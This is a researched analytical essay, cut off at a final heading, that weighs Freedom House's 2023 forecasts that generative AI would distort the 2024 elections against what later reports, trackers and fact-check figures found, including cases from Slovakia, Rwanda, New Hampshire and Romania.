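# Freedom on the Net 2024 and the predictions that AI would disrupt that year's elections

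## What was predicted in 2023

Freedom House, a Washington nonprofit that reports on threats to political freedom, publishes a yearly study of human rights online called Freedom on the Net. In the October 2023 edition, it warned that generative AI, software that produces text, images, audio or video on request, would supercharge disinformation. India, Mexico and the United States were due to vote the following year. In the next edition, published on 16 October 2024, Freedom House reported that AI had been widely used around elections, with little visible effect on results.

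The 2023 predictions may have partly failed. Some were about how much propagandists would use AI and others were about how it would affect the public, and one kind can come true without the other.

### The index and the essay

Freedom on the Net has two parts, an index and an essay, and almost everything about AI is in the essay.

The index scores each country from 0 to 100, with 100 the most free, according to Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2023 Methodology Questions* (2023). A country with 70 points or more counts as Free, one with 40 to 69 as Partly Free, and one with fewer than 40 as Not Free. The points come from 21 questions, or indicators, in three groups: obstacles to access (25 points), limits on content (35) and violations of users' rights (40). In 2023 Iceland scored highest, with 94, and China lowest, with 9.

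Outside analysts did much of the scoring. According to Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net Research Methodology*, staff trained at least one researcher or organisation for each country, who drafted the scores and a narrative report. The researchers for each region then met to critique and adjust the drafts, and staff finally checked that scores were comparable between countries. Budget cuts ended this arrangement with the 2025 edition. More than 85 analysts and advisers worked on the 2023 edition, which covered 70 countries with 88 percent of the world's internet users. Its coverage period, the twelve months that an edition assesses, ran from June 2022 to May 2023, and ChatGPT came out about halfway through.

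The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, criticized the index's method in *Freedom Is Not Free License* (2020), calling it opaque and objecting that it mixed past infringements with current practice. A bigger limit for the question of AI and elections is that the index barely covers the subject. One question, worth 4 of the 100 points, is about content manipulation, Freedom House's term for covert or deceptive shaping of online information by governments or other powerful actors. Another, also worth 4, is about whether online information is diverse and reliable. Analysts answering the first are supposed to consider, among other things, whether coordinated disinformation has "a significant impact on public debate", which is the closest the index comes to measuring propaganda's effect on people. Widespread AI fakes could directly lower a country's score by a few points,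 but the country could lose the same points without any use of AI.

The claims about AI come from *The Repressive Power of Artificial Intelligence* (Funk, Shahbaz and Vesteinsson, 2023), the essay that Freedom House published with the scores. The essay draws on the country reports, staff research and outside trackers such as the AI Incident Database. Its figures on AI count only cases that someone noticed and recorded.

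### Use, reach and effect

A deepfake is an image, video or recording made or altered, usually with AI, to convincingly show something that did not happen. A cheap fake is real footage that someone has cut, spliced or mislabeled without AI to mislead people. Either can be part of an influence operation, a coordinated and usually disguised campaign to shift public opinion.

One can ask whether people made any such item with AI (use), how many others saw it (reach), and whether it changed anybody's vote or trust (effect). A fake may have no viewers, or millions who watch it without changing their minds. Evidence of use is fairly easy to collect, since a single clip is enough, but evidence of effect is very hard to get. Much of the confusion about 2024 comes from people presenting evidence of use as evidence of effect.

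### What Freedom House counted

Funk and colleagues found at least 16 countries in which someone had used AI tools to distort information on political or social issues. They thought this was probably an undercount. Fact-checkers have trouble proving that a clip came from an AI system, in part because many AI companies do not require labels. They also have trouble working out who made it. Funk and colleagues also found progovernment commentators in at least 47 countries, double the number a decade before. These commentators covertly or deceptively push a government's line online, often for pay.

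The count of 47 countries covers propaganda by people working for governments, while the count of 16 covers AI use by anyone, so the 16 can't be read as a third of the 47. For example, Imran Khan was out of office and in open conflict with Pakistan's military-backed establishment when he shared an AI-generated video of a woman facing down riot police. In the United States, accounts affiliated with the Trump and DeSantis campaigns used AI content against each other in a party primary. Both figures also count countries, so they don't measure how much of this content appeared in each one.

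The cases are mostly evidence that AI was used. During Nigeria's elections of February 2023, an AI-manipulated audio clip seemed to catch an opposition presidential candidate planning to rig the vote. Freedom on the Net 2023 reported that the clip spread on social media, but gave no figure for its reach. It described the effect only as a possibility, saying that the clip "threatened to inflame" partisan hostility and old doubts about the electoral system.

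Venezuelan state media shared videos in which AI-generated newsreaders from a nonexistent channel praised the government's record. Clients of Synthesia, a company that sells AI-generated presenters, had made the videos with its tool, which the company said violated its terms of service. Freedom House at first wrote that Synthesia itself had created the broadcast, and corrected this in November 2023. Graphika, a research firm, also linked Synthesia to Wolf News, an invented station that aimed messages favourable to the Chinese Communist Party at American viewers. Funk and colleagues reported that the videos were of poor quality and did not spread widely.

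During Turkey's 2023 election campaign, a widely circulated video appeared to show an outlawed Kurdish militant group supporting the opposition candidate, Kemal Kılıçdaroğlu. It was a crude fake made by splicing a few clips together. President Erdoğan promoted it as substantially true, while apparently conceding that someone might have doctored it.

### The forecasts

From this material the authors drew a number of forecasts. Five of them matter for judging 2024.

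1. Manipulators would rely more on AI. Progovernment commentators and the firms that work with them would "undoubtedly" make more use of tools that turn out text, audio, images and video in bulk. Cheap consumer products had lowered the cost of entry, and the networks for distributing the output already existed. This is a forecast about use and the most confident of the five.
2. The information space would grow "more diluted and polluted with fabrications", and the internet would become a worse source of reliable and diverse content. The authors proposed no measure of pollution.
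3. AI was "likely to compound the impact" of the existing networks of commentators on public debate. This one is about effect, and the word "likely" makes it softer than the first.
4. The liar's dividend would grow. This is the benefit a person gains by dismissing genuine evidence as fake once the public knows that fakes are common. In April 2023 leaked recordings caught Palanivel Thiagarajan, a prominent figure in the ruling party of the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, disparaging colleagues. Thiagarajan called the clips machine-generated; independent researchers found that at least one was authentic. Strictly, the authors wrote in the present tense, that AI fakes were already making the problem worse, so the forecast lies in their expectation that fakes would multiply.
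5. Cuts to platform safety teams would make the 2024 elections more dangerous. X, formerly Twitter, had dismissed experts on trust and safety and on whole regions of the world after Elon Musk bought it in October 2022, and Meta, Google, Microsoft and others had cut teams that worked on elections, AI ethics or content moderation. With those people went knowledge of local parties and disinformation networks. Companies seemed to be betting that AI could replace them, and the authors thought the stakes of that bet were high "ahead of 2024 elections in pivotal countries".

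The predictions also came with caveats. Governments and their contractors take time to adopt new technology, and adoption might be slower in places where other languages are spoken, because the early tools worked best in English. AI would build on older tactics but "may never replace them entirely".

It is hard to tell how strongly Freedom House meant all this, because its wording varies enough to support quoting it as either alarmist or careful. In the key findings, generative AI "threatens to supercharge" disinformation campaigns, while a chapter heading reads "Generative AI Supercharges Disinformation". In the PDF of *The Repressive Power of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the phrase in the policy recommendations is "will supercharge", but a graphic describes AI as "slowly beginning to enhance" such campaigns. Michael Abramowitz, then Freedom House's president, used "can be used to supercharge"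 in the press release, *Advances in Artificial Intelligence Are Amplifying a Crisis for Human Rights Online* (2023).

None of the five forecasts included a probability, and only the one about safety teams included a year. The others were for "the coming years" or had no date. Funk and colleagues also argued that deepfakes add to a "decaying information space" even when people immediately recognize them as fake. It is difficult to think of an observation that would count against that claim. They did not predict that AI would decide an election, so whether it did is not a test of their forecasts.

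### Louder warnings

Other people came closer to making that prediction. On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, testified before a subcommittee of the US Senate. Senator Josh Hawley had been reading a paper on language models that predict how groups of people will answer opinion surveys. He asked whether campaigns or foreign governments could use such predictions to tune their messages to voters, and whether that should worry anyone before an election. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing, Altman called it "one of my areas of greatest concern" and extended the concern to models that persuade people in one-on-one conversation. He added that an election was coming the next year and the models were getting better. But he also qualified his warning, saying that people had learned fairly quickly to distrust photoshopped images and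 that this would be like that, "but on steroids".

The tone was firmer by July, when Axios' *How AI will turbocharge misinformation* (2023) reported that many experts saw "a near-certain rise in misinformation" and cited estimates that AI could soon generate 99 percent or more of all information on the internet. In October, RAND's *The United States Isn't Ready for the New Age of AI-Fueled Disinformation* (2023), a commentary for TIME, opened with a plan described in 2019 by the Chinese researcher Li Bicheng. Li imagined a large number of fake online personae, controlled by AI and just realistic enough to shift the consensus on subjects that matter to the Chinese Communist Party.

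Most of these warnings assume that misinformation affects votes by changing what people think. *Generative AI and the Future of Elections*, a California Institute of Technology policy brief (Alvarez, Eberhardt and Linegar, 2023), raised concerns about realistic, closely targeted falsehoods on where and when to vote. These can keep people from voting without changing their views of the candidates, for example by sending them to the polls on the wrong day.

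The World Economic Forum surveyed about 1,500 experts and policymakers in autumn 2023 for its *Global Risks Report 2024*. They ranked misinformation and disinformation as the top global risk for the next two years, and the Forum attributed much of the concern to AI. The survey is good evidence of what worried experts and policymakers that autumn. It is weaker as a forecast, because a ranking of worries doesn't show how likely any of them was, and the category covered misinformation of every kind.

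### The sceptics

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, had been doubtful since the spring. In March 2023 LLaMA, a language model that Meta had meant to share only with approved researchers, leaked to the public, and many experts expected an explosion of scams and disinformation. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *The LLaMA Is Out of the Bag* that slightly weaker models had been public for years and that they knew of no documented malicious use, apart from one research study. They thought it unlikely that such use was going unreported, because plenty of harmless or lazy misuse had come to light, from students' essays to the machine-written submissions that overwhelmed a science fiction magazine.

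Narayanan and Kapoor added "We could be wrong about this" and said people should think again about the risk if there were still no reports of malicious use after some months. Freedom House's cases that October don't quite settle the question, because the Nigerian clip was audio and the Venezuelan newsreaders were video, whereas LLaMA writes text. The closest to a text case was Team Jorge, an Israeli firm for hire whose platform could reportedly generate posts from keywords and publish them through fake accounts. Narayanan and Kapoor also conceded that the biggest threat from language models was probably personalised conversation, which fits badly with the rest of their argument and is close to what Altman would tell the Senate two months later.

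*How to Prepare for the Deluge of Generative AI on Social Media*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in June 2023, argued that the expensive part of a disinformation campaign had always been getting a lie in front of people, and that generative AI did nothing to change that. Its example was a fake image of an explosion near the Pentagon, which briefly moved the stock market that May. The image was clumsy, with fence bars that merged into each other, and an old photograph of a bombing could have had the same effect. It spread because the hoaxer had a paid blue check mark on Twitter that looked like a news organisation's, and because verified accounts with large followings shared it. The paper also noted that studies of Russia's social media operation in the 2016 US election had found no meaningful effect on attitudes or votes.

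Kapoor and Narayanan had no doubt that campaigns would deploy many more deepfakes in the 2024 cycle. If those deepfakes reached voters, they would put much of the blame on platforms that had rolled back their protections. They agreed with Freedom House on both points, but disagreed about whether cheaper production would make existing propaganda networks more effective, which Funk and colleagues thought likely.

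In *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), published in a Harvard journal, Simon, Altay and Mercier argued against three fears about generative AI. They wrote that more misinformation would not necessarily lead people to consume more of it, because demand limits consumption. There is already far more misinformation than anyone reads, and a small group of very active users with strong partisan views or little trust in institutions accounts for most of the consumption. Better-made misinformation would still not reach most people, who get their news from a few mainstream outlets. Generative AI also does not improve the systems that deliver personalised messages to the right person, and studies of targeted political advertising find small effects that depend heavily on context.

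On the second point, they calculated that AI would have to raise the appeal of misleading content 20 to 100 times as much as it raised the appeal of reliable content to tip the balance towards misinformation. Suppose one item in every hundred that people read is misleading. If the appeal of reliable news rises by 1 percent, people read about one more reliable item. For misleading news to gain as much, its appeal has to rise by 99 percent. The calculation covers average reading habits, so it addresses the fear that AI would pollute information in general, but it has little bearing on a single well-timed fake in a close race or a false polling date.

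They disagreed with Freedom House more directly on the liar's dividend. Politicians could deny real evidence long before generative AI, as Donald Trump did when he questioned the authenticity of the "Access Hollywood" tape. They argued that whether a denial works depends mostly on partisanship and on how much people already trust the person making it. The Tamil Nadu affair is compatible with either view, because it shows a politician trying the excuse, but Funk and colleagues gave no evidence on how many people believed it.

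The weakest part of the sceptics' case is the narrow range of their evidence. Simon, Altay and Mercier said that it came mostly from wealthy democracies with competitive media, and that they could not rule out worse effects elsewhere. Many of Freedom House's cases came from Nigeria, Venezuela, Pakistan and Ethiopia, so the two sides were to some extent describing different countries.

In *Political Disinformation and AI* (2023), the security technologist Bruce Schneier listed several elections of the generative AI era that had passed with "no significant disinformation issues", including those in Thailand, Spain, Greece and Turkey. "Maybe this will all turn out okay", he wrote, while urging researchers to find out sooner what to expect. Turkey is an odd inclusion, since Funk and colleagues described a spliced video and large numbers of bots there, and it makes sense only if fakes made without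 generative AI don't count. The list did not include Slovakia, where a faked recording of a party leader had circulated just before the vote of 30 September 2023.

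## What the 2024 report found about AI

*Freedom on the Net 2024* (Funk, Vesteinsson and Baker, 2024) covered 72 countries, home to 87 percent of the world's internet users, from June 2023 to May 2024. Forty-one of them held or prepared for nationwide elections during that period. Many of the year's votes came after that period. The European Parliament elections took place in June, and Rwanda and Venezuela voted in July. The US election, which Hawley and Altman had been discussing, took place in November, about three weeks after Freedom House published the report. The report mentions some later events, such as Venezuela's disputed presidential count, but its country totals stop at the end of May.

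Freedom House's *Acknowledgements* (2024) lists seven funders of the report, including Google, Verizon, the Dutch foreign ministry and the US State Department's human rights bureau, and includes a statement of editorial independence. Google sells generative AI and owns YouTube, so its funding is relevant to the finding that AI did little harm. But the evidence cited for that finding came from outside Freedom House, and anyone can check it.

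### A small effect, so far

Funk and colleagues wrote that people frequently used generative AI to create false and misleading content during the coverage period. But they wrote that AI "does not yet seem to have dramatically enhanced the impact of influence operations", and that the available evidence suggested disinformation campaigns using it had "a minimal impact on electoral outcomes".

This is less of a reversal than it looks. The 2023 essay, which Funk and Vesteinsson also co-wrote, had called AI likely to compound the impact of existing propaganda networks. The 2024 finding allows for a smaller increase, and the word "yet" allows for a bigger one later. Still, anyone who had taken "supercharge" at face value would have expected a dramatic increase.

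Freedom House did little to publicise its finding that AI's impact on the elections was minimal. Its press release, *Election Meddling and a Growing Assault on Free Expression Online* (2024), leaves out that judgment. It lists the use of AI in elections, in ways "ranging from innocuous to highly deceptive", among the key findings and adds that not enough research exists on its impact. A commentary from the same day, *To Safeguard Democracy, We Must Rebuild Trust Online* (2024), does not mention AI, which had been in the title of the previous year's main essay. News coverage followed the press release. The Record's *More than two dozen countries have used internet outages to sway elections* (2024) covered the use of AI and the difficulty of detecting it, but not its effect.

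Neither the essay nor the press release gives a number of countries to compare with the 16 in 2023. Funk and colleagues described campaigns or propagandists using AI in five countries: Argentina, Belarus, Indonesia, Pakistan and Rwanda. These are examples, so they can't serve as a count. The word "frequently" may well be right, but it doesn't show whether use had increased since the previous edition, or by how much.

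### The evidence

To support their claim, Funk and colleagues referred in general to investigations by civil society, academics and the media, but the one they described was by OpenAI. On 30 May 2024, OpenAI reported in *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) that over three months it had disrupted five covert operations that were using its models. Two were Russian, one was Chinese, one was Iranian, and STOIC, a commercial company in Israel, ran the fifth.

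The operators used the models for fairly routine tasks. One Russian group, which OpenAI named Bad Grammar, debugged the code for a Telegram bot and wrote short political comments in Russian and English. The Chinese network, known as Spamouflage, researched activity on social media and wrote posts in Chinese, English, Japanese and Korean. Other tasks included translating articles and inventing names and biographies for fake accounts. Some networks generated replies to their own posts to make it look as though other people were interested in them.

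OpenAI rated the operations on the Breakout Scale, a Brookings Institution measure that runs from 1 for the least impact to 6 for the most. None scored above 2, the rating for an operation that posts on several platforms without spreading to communities of real users. AI let the operators write more, with fewer language errors, but it did not get them an audience. This fits the argument in *How to Prepare for the Deluge of Generative AI on Social Media* that distribution was the hard part.

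OpenAI's account of these five cases is valuable because the company could see what the operators asked its models to do, which outside researchers usually can't. If hardly anyone saw the posts, they can't have changed many votes. But OpenAI was reporting on the misuse of its own product and had an obvious interest in that misuse being harmless. It could also report only on operations it had caught using its own models, so it would have missed propagandists who ran a freely downloadable model on their own computers. The company also conceded that it doesn't always know how people distribute what its products generate.

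The other figure comes from the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), an independently run body that the EU established in 2018 and that works with fact-checkers. Funk and colleagues reported that EDMO had found generative AI in only about 4 percent of the false and misleading narratives it detected in June 2024, the month of the European Parliament elections. The true share was probably higher, because a machine-written article looks much like any other. But if AI had been flooding Europe with fabrications, fact-checkers should have found it more often, so the figure is fairly good evidence that this didn't happen. It is weak evidence about AI's effect on votes, because it measures only how often AI was used, and even a small share could include a fake that a great many people saw.

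In the 2024 edition, the average score for limits on content fell to its lowest level in more than a decade, excluding the two countries that were new to the study. The drop is only weak evidence for the 2023 forecast of a more polluted internet, because the score also reflects blocked websites, censorship laws and self-censorship.

### Two explanations and a research gap

Funk and colleagues gave two reasons why AI had not done more. Governments and the people they employ need time to work new techniques into their operations, and AI is only one of many tools they have. Both points had already appeared as caveats in the 2023 essay, so they are not after-the-fact explanations for a failed prediction.

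If slow adoption limited AI's effect, that effect should grow as propagandists get more practice, but if AI is just one tool among many, they could master it and still gain very little. The OpenAI cases are some evidence for the second explanation, because those operators had already adopted AI and were using it to produce more and better text, yet still had no audience. However, some of them had published messages in which the model refused their requests, which suggests they had little practice with it.

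Freedom on the Net 2024 also acknowledged "a major research gap", both in detecting influence operations and in identifying which ones use generative AI. Elsewhere it described how researchers had been losing access to data. X had put its data interface for researchers behind a very expensive paywall, and in September 2023 it banned nearly all scraping, the automated copying of material from its site. In August 2024 Meta shut down CrowdTangle, a tool for following in real time what was spreading on Facebook and Instagram, and replaced it with a much more limited one. CrowdTangle closed after the report's coverage period, so its loss can't explain why there was little evidence from before June 2024, but it did make that period harder to study afterwards.

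Political pressure also hindered research and fact-checking. The Election Integrity Partnership, a coalition that had analysed false claims about the 2020 US election, faced lawsuits, harassment and subpoenas from Republicans in the House of Representatives, after false allegations that its work had fuelled government censorship. In South Korea, ruling-party legislators campaigned against SNUFactCheck, the country's main fact-checking platform, calling it biased. It reportedly lost a major sponsor as a result and suspended its work in August 2024.

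Freedom on the Net 2024 reports a minimal impact and a major research gap in the same paragraph, which is awkward. The safest reading is that nobody had found signs of a large effect. An AI campaign that swung a national election by several points would be hard to hide, even from researchers with poor access to data, but one that moved half a point in a close race could easily go unnoticed. Funk and colleagues cited no survey or experiment that measured whether AI content had changed anyone's vote.

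### What people used AI for

Some uses of AI were not deceptive. Before Pakistan's election of February 2024, the military imprisoned former prime minister Imran Khan, barred him from running and forced candidates from his party, the PTI, to stand as independents. At the party's online rallies, an AI avatar of Khan delivered speeches he had written in prison. The authorities responded with more censorship, and users reported trouble getting online during the rallies. Independents backed by Khan still won the most seats, as Freedom House reported in an analysis of the results. There is no way to separate the avatar's influence from that of Khan's popularity or anger at the crackdown.

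Belarus's exiled opposition invented a candidate, an AI chatbot named Yas Gaspadar, who could supposedly speak freely to voters because nobody could arrest him. The parliamentary elections of February 2024 were openly rigged, so the candidate could not affect the result and instead mocked the government's controls. EDMO's *Generative AI and disinformation in 2024 elections* counts the chatbot, along with voice cloning in India, among the positive uses of the technology.

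Prabowo Subianto, who won Indonesia's presidential election in February 2024, is a former military commander facing credible allegations of human rights abuses. His campaign used an AI-generated avatar to present him as cuddly and obsessed with cats. Funk and colleagues wrote that this appealed to younger voters and was "effectively papering over" the allegations. This is a stronger claim about effect than they made about any disinformation campaign, but they offered no evidence for it. Their main finding of minimal impact was about disinformation, so it would still be true even if AI did help Prabowo with young voters.

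Both candidates in Argentina's November 2023 presidential runoff, Javier Milei and Sergio Massa, used AI-generated memes. Massa's camp also posted an AI-manipulated video in which Milei appeared to talk about a private market for human organs. It mocked something Milei had said earlier. Funk and colleagues treated it as satire, although a viewer without that context might have taken it as real.

Rwanda is the clearest case of covert propaganda. Researchers at Clemson University uncovered a network of more than 464 accounts on X that began pushing pro-government messages in January 2024, six months before the election, according to Freedom House's 2024 country report, *Rwanda*. The accounts flooded hashtags to drown out critical journalism. They also used AI-generated images to suggest that the opposition politician Victoire Ingabire Umuhoza belonged to rebel groups in the Democratic Republic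 of the Congo.

Earlier campaigns in Rwanda had posted the same text from many accounts, which makes a network fairly easy to spot. This one used ChatGPT and other language models to vary the wording, which the researchers thought may have helped it evade detection. The varied wording may also make such networks harder to count. It is doubtful that AI affected the election, because the courts had already upheld Ingabire's exclusion from a vote that Freedom House described as tightly controlled.

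In 2023, Narayanan and Kapoor knew of almost no malicious use of language models. By the middle of 2024 there were several well-documented cases, including the Rwandan network and the five operations OpenAI reported. Freedom House was right that such use was coming, though Narayanan and Kapoor had been right to doubt that it was already widespread in 2023.

Funk and colleagues also reported that chatbots from major technology companies had given wrong or only partly accurate answers about registering to vote, voting by mail and other procedures in several elections. They did not name the chatbots or the countries. In 2023, Alvarez and colleagues had worried about people using AI to spread false voting instructions deliberately. Chatbot errors could do the same harm by accident, but there are no figures on how many voters asked a chatbot, or how many believed the answer and missed their chance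 to vote.

### What the report blamed more

Most of the essay is about older methods. In at least 25 of the 41 countries with elections, governments blocked websites with political, social or religious content, restricted social media platforms or cut off the internet. Blocking websites was the most common of these methods and full shutdowns the least common, although The Record put "internet outages" in its headline. By blocking selected sites, a government can suppress reports of corruption or irregularities while leaving favourable content online.

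A week before Cambodia's July 2023 election, officials ordered internet providers to block independent news sites. In Bangladesh, the authorities restricted connections in October 2023 during a large rally by the main opposition party. The Venezuelan government blocked websites that showed voters where to vote in an opposition primary. On Pakistan's election day, some voters said that restrictions on mobile networks had made it harder to find their polling stations. The effect was close to what Alvarez and colleagues had feared from AI, although these governments restricted access to information rather than faking it.

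Progovernment commentators were active in at least 21 of the 41 countries. The 2023 figure of 47 was out of all 70 countries in that edition, with or without elections, so the two numbers do not show a decline. Freedom House estimated that 66 percent of internet users lived in countries where the authorities deployed such commentators. Much of the work had moved to public relations firms and influencers, which lets politicians deny involvement. Azerbaijan's government gave foreign content creators free travel and accommodation in Baku, and they praised the integrity of an election the government had heavily manipulated. In Taiwan, fashion and makeup influencers posted false claims of vote rigging that matched a campaign originating in China. As Funk and colleagues described them, neither case needed AI. The influencers already had an audience that trusted them, which the operations in OpenAI's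 disclosure lacked.

Like the counts of AI use, the figures of 25 and 21 for censorship and covert propaganda do not measure how many votes changed. Funk and colleagues wrote that content manipulation could even win an election, but they measured its effect no better than they measured AI's. The case is stronger for censorship because people can't easily read a website that their government has blocked, though it is unclear whether reading it would have changed their vote.

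### New rules for campaigns

The fears of 2023 also led regulators in at least 11 of the 41 countries to issue rules or official guidance on the use of generative AI in elections. South Korea, which held legislative elections in April 2024, had one of the strictest laws. It banned deepfakes in campaign material for the 90 days before the vote, with penalties of up to seven years in prison or a fine of 50 million won (about $39,000). Before that period, campaigns could publish AI-generated material if they labelled it. Election regulators could also order the removal of content that broke the law.

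Taiwan's law, from June 2023, is much narrower. A candidate can report a misleading deepfake of themselves to the social media company for removal if technical experts at law enforcement agencies confirm that AI generated it. Funk and colleagues considered this more proportionate. A campaign that posted Massa's organ-market video in South Korea in the last weeks before an election would probably have broken the law, even if it was meant as a joke. In Taiwan, Milei would have had to report the video, and the platform would have had to remove it only if it was misleading. The Taiwanese approach leaves more room for satire, but it depends on experts identifying AI-generated content, which fact-checkers had found difficult in 2023. It also doesn't cover fakes made without AI, such as the spliced video that Erdoğan promoted in Turkey.

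The United States adopted no federal rules on AI in elections, but at least 19 state legislatures had passed laws on it by July 2024, according to a Brennan Center for Justice count that Freedom on the Net 2024 cited. Florida required labels on political advertisements with AI-generated content. Michigan did too, and added criminal penalties for using unlabelled AI to deceive voters in the 90 days before an election. In April 2024 the European Commission published guidelines that asked large platforms to label AI-generated content, among other measures.

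Funk and colleagues thought it was too early to judge whether such measures worked. Rules like South Korea's may have deterred some campaigns from using deepfakes. If so, the warnings helped prevent part of what was predicted. But the rules are very unlikely to have deterred the Rwandan network or the operations that OpenAI disrupted, because the people running them were already hiding their identities.

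## What was counted after the 2024 votes

Freedom House published its finding before the US election, when it had few figures to draw on. By the middle of 2025, researchers, journalists and companies had published several counts that covered more of the year. Together, they show that people used AI in most of the countries that voted and that AI content made up a small part of the misinformation found, but none of them measured AI's effect on votes.

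### Counts of incidents

CETaS, a security research centre at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, looked for viral AI-enabled disinformation and deepfakes in the UK, French and European Parliament elections in the summer of 2024. It confirmed 16 cases in the UK and 11 in the EU and French elections combined. These figures appear in *Don’t Panic (Yet)*, a long review of the evidence by Simon and Altay (2025), who also co-wrote *Misinformation reloaded?*. Counting only viral items gives a better indication of reach than listing every fake. But CETaS worked from published material, so the 27 cases would not include a fake that circulated in private chats unnoticed by journalists or fact-checkers.

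Stockwell, CETaS's lead author on the subject, told a UK parliamentary committee in January 2025 that the centre had found no conclusive evidence that AI-generated falsehoods meaningfully affected any 2024 election result (*Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute*). *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections*, a summary of the centre's November report by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, quotes the report as finding "far higher – albeit still relatively moderate" volumes of them in the US campaign than in earlier elections, including deepfake smears, invented celebrity endorsements and bots with links to Russia and China. Stockwell (2025), in *Lessons Learned*, still reported no measurable impact on the US result.

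In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton sceptics Kapoor and Narayanan examined all 78 cases in WIRED magazine's worldwide database. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. They classed wrong answers from chatbots as non-deceptive, since nobody intended the error. The most common non-deceptive use was campaigning. For example, a Californian candidate with laryngitis typed messages at meet-and-greets and had a clone of his own voice read them out.

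For each of the 39 deceptive cases, the estimated cost of making similar content without AI, using photo editors, video editors or voice actors, was no more than a few hundred dollars. One video in the database used a hired actor and no AI. The estimates are for single items, so they don't cover the cost of writing thousands of differently worded posts, as the Rwandan network did with language models.

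The broadest count is *The Role of Generative AI Use in 2024 Elections Worldwide* (2025), by the International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), a scientific body based in Switzerland. The IPIE collected 215 incidents of generative AI use from media reports on the 50 countries that held competitive national elections in 2024, and found at least one incident in 80 percent of those countries. Candidates and parties were responsible for a quarter of the incidents and foreign actors for a fifth, while 46 percent had no known source.

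The panel also reported that 69 percent of incidents "were described as having a harmful role in the election". This figure reflects how people portrayed the incidents, not what effect they had, and journalists are more likely to write about a malicious deepfake than about a translated speech. The study measures the use of generative AI, and IPIE (2025) conceded in its press release that the technology's impact on particular elections remains difficult to measure.

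Trackers of the same year reached quite different totals. Kapoor and Narayanan counted 78 cases and the panel counted 215, while the German Marshall Fund's *Spitting Images*, a deepfake tracker that starts in September 2023, had 133 when Kapoor and Narayanan checked it. Some of the gap comes from different dates and definitions, and some must come from missed cases. The German Council on Foreign Relations (DGAP) ran into this problem in its six-country study, *AI Democracy Initiative*, because political actors often have no incentive to disclose that they used AI. *The good, the bad, and the obscure* (Gulbrandsen, Just and Peters, 2026) combines two of the trackers and describes its material only as uses "that came to public attention".

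### Shares of fact-checked content

Other researchers and companies worked out what share of misinformation involved AI. Meta's figure got the most attention. In December, Clegg (2024), then Meta's president of global affairs, wrote in *What We Saw on Our Platforms During 2024's Global Elections* that AI content on elections, politics and social topics came to less than 1 percent of all fact-checked misinformation during the year's major elections. Simon and Altay gathered several similar figures, including some from Logically Facts, a fact-checking organisation, and the News Literacy Project, which tracked election misinformation in the United States.

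| Sample | What the share is a share of | AI share |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, 11 major elections | All fact-checked misinformation on its platforms | Under 1% |
| WhatsApp in India | 1,858 viral messages | About 1% |
| Logically Facts | Its own 1,695 fact-checks | 1.35% |
| Bangladesh | Content that professional fact-checkers reviewed | 1.9% |
| News Literacy Project, US | Examples of election misinformation | About 6% |

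These figures are all low, as was the 4 percent that Freedom House had cited for Europe. But apart from the Indian figure, they are shares of what fact-checkers or trackers picked out, not of what voters saw. Fact-checkers choose items that seem important, suspicious and possible to check, and each item counts once, however many people saw it. Suppose they check 100 items, of which one is a deepfake with 10 million views and the other 99 have 10,000 views each. AI then accounts for 1 percent of the items and 91 percent of the views. If the deepfake had only 50 views, it would still be 1 percent of the items.

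It isn't clear whether the real figures are too high or too low. Fact-checkers miss some AI-written text, which lowers the AI share, as it probably did for the European figure. But deepfakes were a major news story that year, so fact-checkers may have searched for them, which would raise it. The WhatsApp study avoids part of the problem because it started from messages that had gone viral, whether or not anyone had checked them.

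As Clegg worded it, Meta's figure compared AI content about elections, politics or social topics with all fact-checked misinformation, which presumably included health hoaxes and the like. The share of political misinformation that used AI would then be higher than the published figure, though probably still small. Outsiders can't easily check this, since Meta had closed CrowdTangle four months earlier.

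### New Hampshire, Slovakia and Romania

A few famous cases caused much of the worry about 2024. In January 2024, New Hampshire voters received recorded calls in which an AI clone of President Biden's voice asked them not to vote in the state's primary. The Federal Communications Commission fined the man responsible $6 million. The calls were close to what Alvarez and colleagues had feared in 2023. Kapoor and Narayanan pointed out that a voice impersonator could have made the same recording, and that it would work only on people who believed the president was calling them personally.

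Nobody has established how many voters stayed home because of the call. Biden, who was not on the ballot, won easily on write-in votes, so the call did not change the winner. *AI-pocalypse Now* (Carr and Köhler, 2024), an analysis for the Munich Security Conference, noted that people quickly uncovered both the fake call and the deepfake videos that a China-based operation had spread before Taiwan's election the same month.

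People cite the Slovak election more often than any other as one swung by AI. Two days before the vote on 30 September 2023, a fake recording began to circulate in which Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, and the journalist Monika Tódová appeared to discuss how to rig the election. *Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax* (Kőváry Sólymos, 2023) reports that the recording spread on social networks and through chain emails, and that tens of thousands of people heard it. Šimečka's party lost to the party of Robert Fico, who is friendlier to Russia.

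De Nadal and Jančárik (2024), in *Beyond the deepfake hype*, rejected the idea that the recording explains the result. Many Slovaks already distrusted their institutions and sympathised with Russia, which helps explain why the fake found an audience and why Fico won. *The Mobilising Effect of AI-Generated Misinformation*, a paper from early 2024, instead argues that the recording played a key role in rousing disenchanted voters, but concedes that its analysis is speculative because there was so little data.

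The margin supports De Nadal and Jančárik. Fico's party finished about five points ahead, or roughly 150,000 votes. Each person who switches from one party to the other narrows the margin by two votes, so about 75,000 people would have had to switch because of the recording. If only tens of thousands heard it, most or all of them would have had to switch. The true audience may have been larger, since nobody can count chain emails, and a smaller shift could still have affected which parties could form a coalition. But there is no good evidence that the recording decided who came first.

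Romania's case is different because the Constitutional Court annulled the first round of the presidential election on 6 December 2024. Călin Georgescu, a far-right outsider who had barely registered in polls, had come first in that round on 24 November. Intelligence documents that the president declassified on 4 December described a coordinated TikTok campaign for Georgescu, involving thousands of accounts and influencers paid to promote him. The court mentioned artificial intelligence and the opaque use of digital technology in its ruling, but the published evidence was mainly about coordinated accounts and hidden payments rather than deepfakes. The ruling does not prove that the campaign won Georgescu the round, but if it did, it did so by getting real videos of him in front of a great many people.

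### Why so little happened

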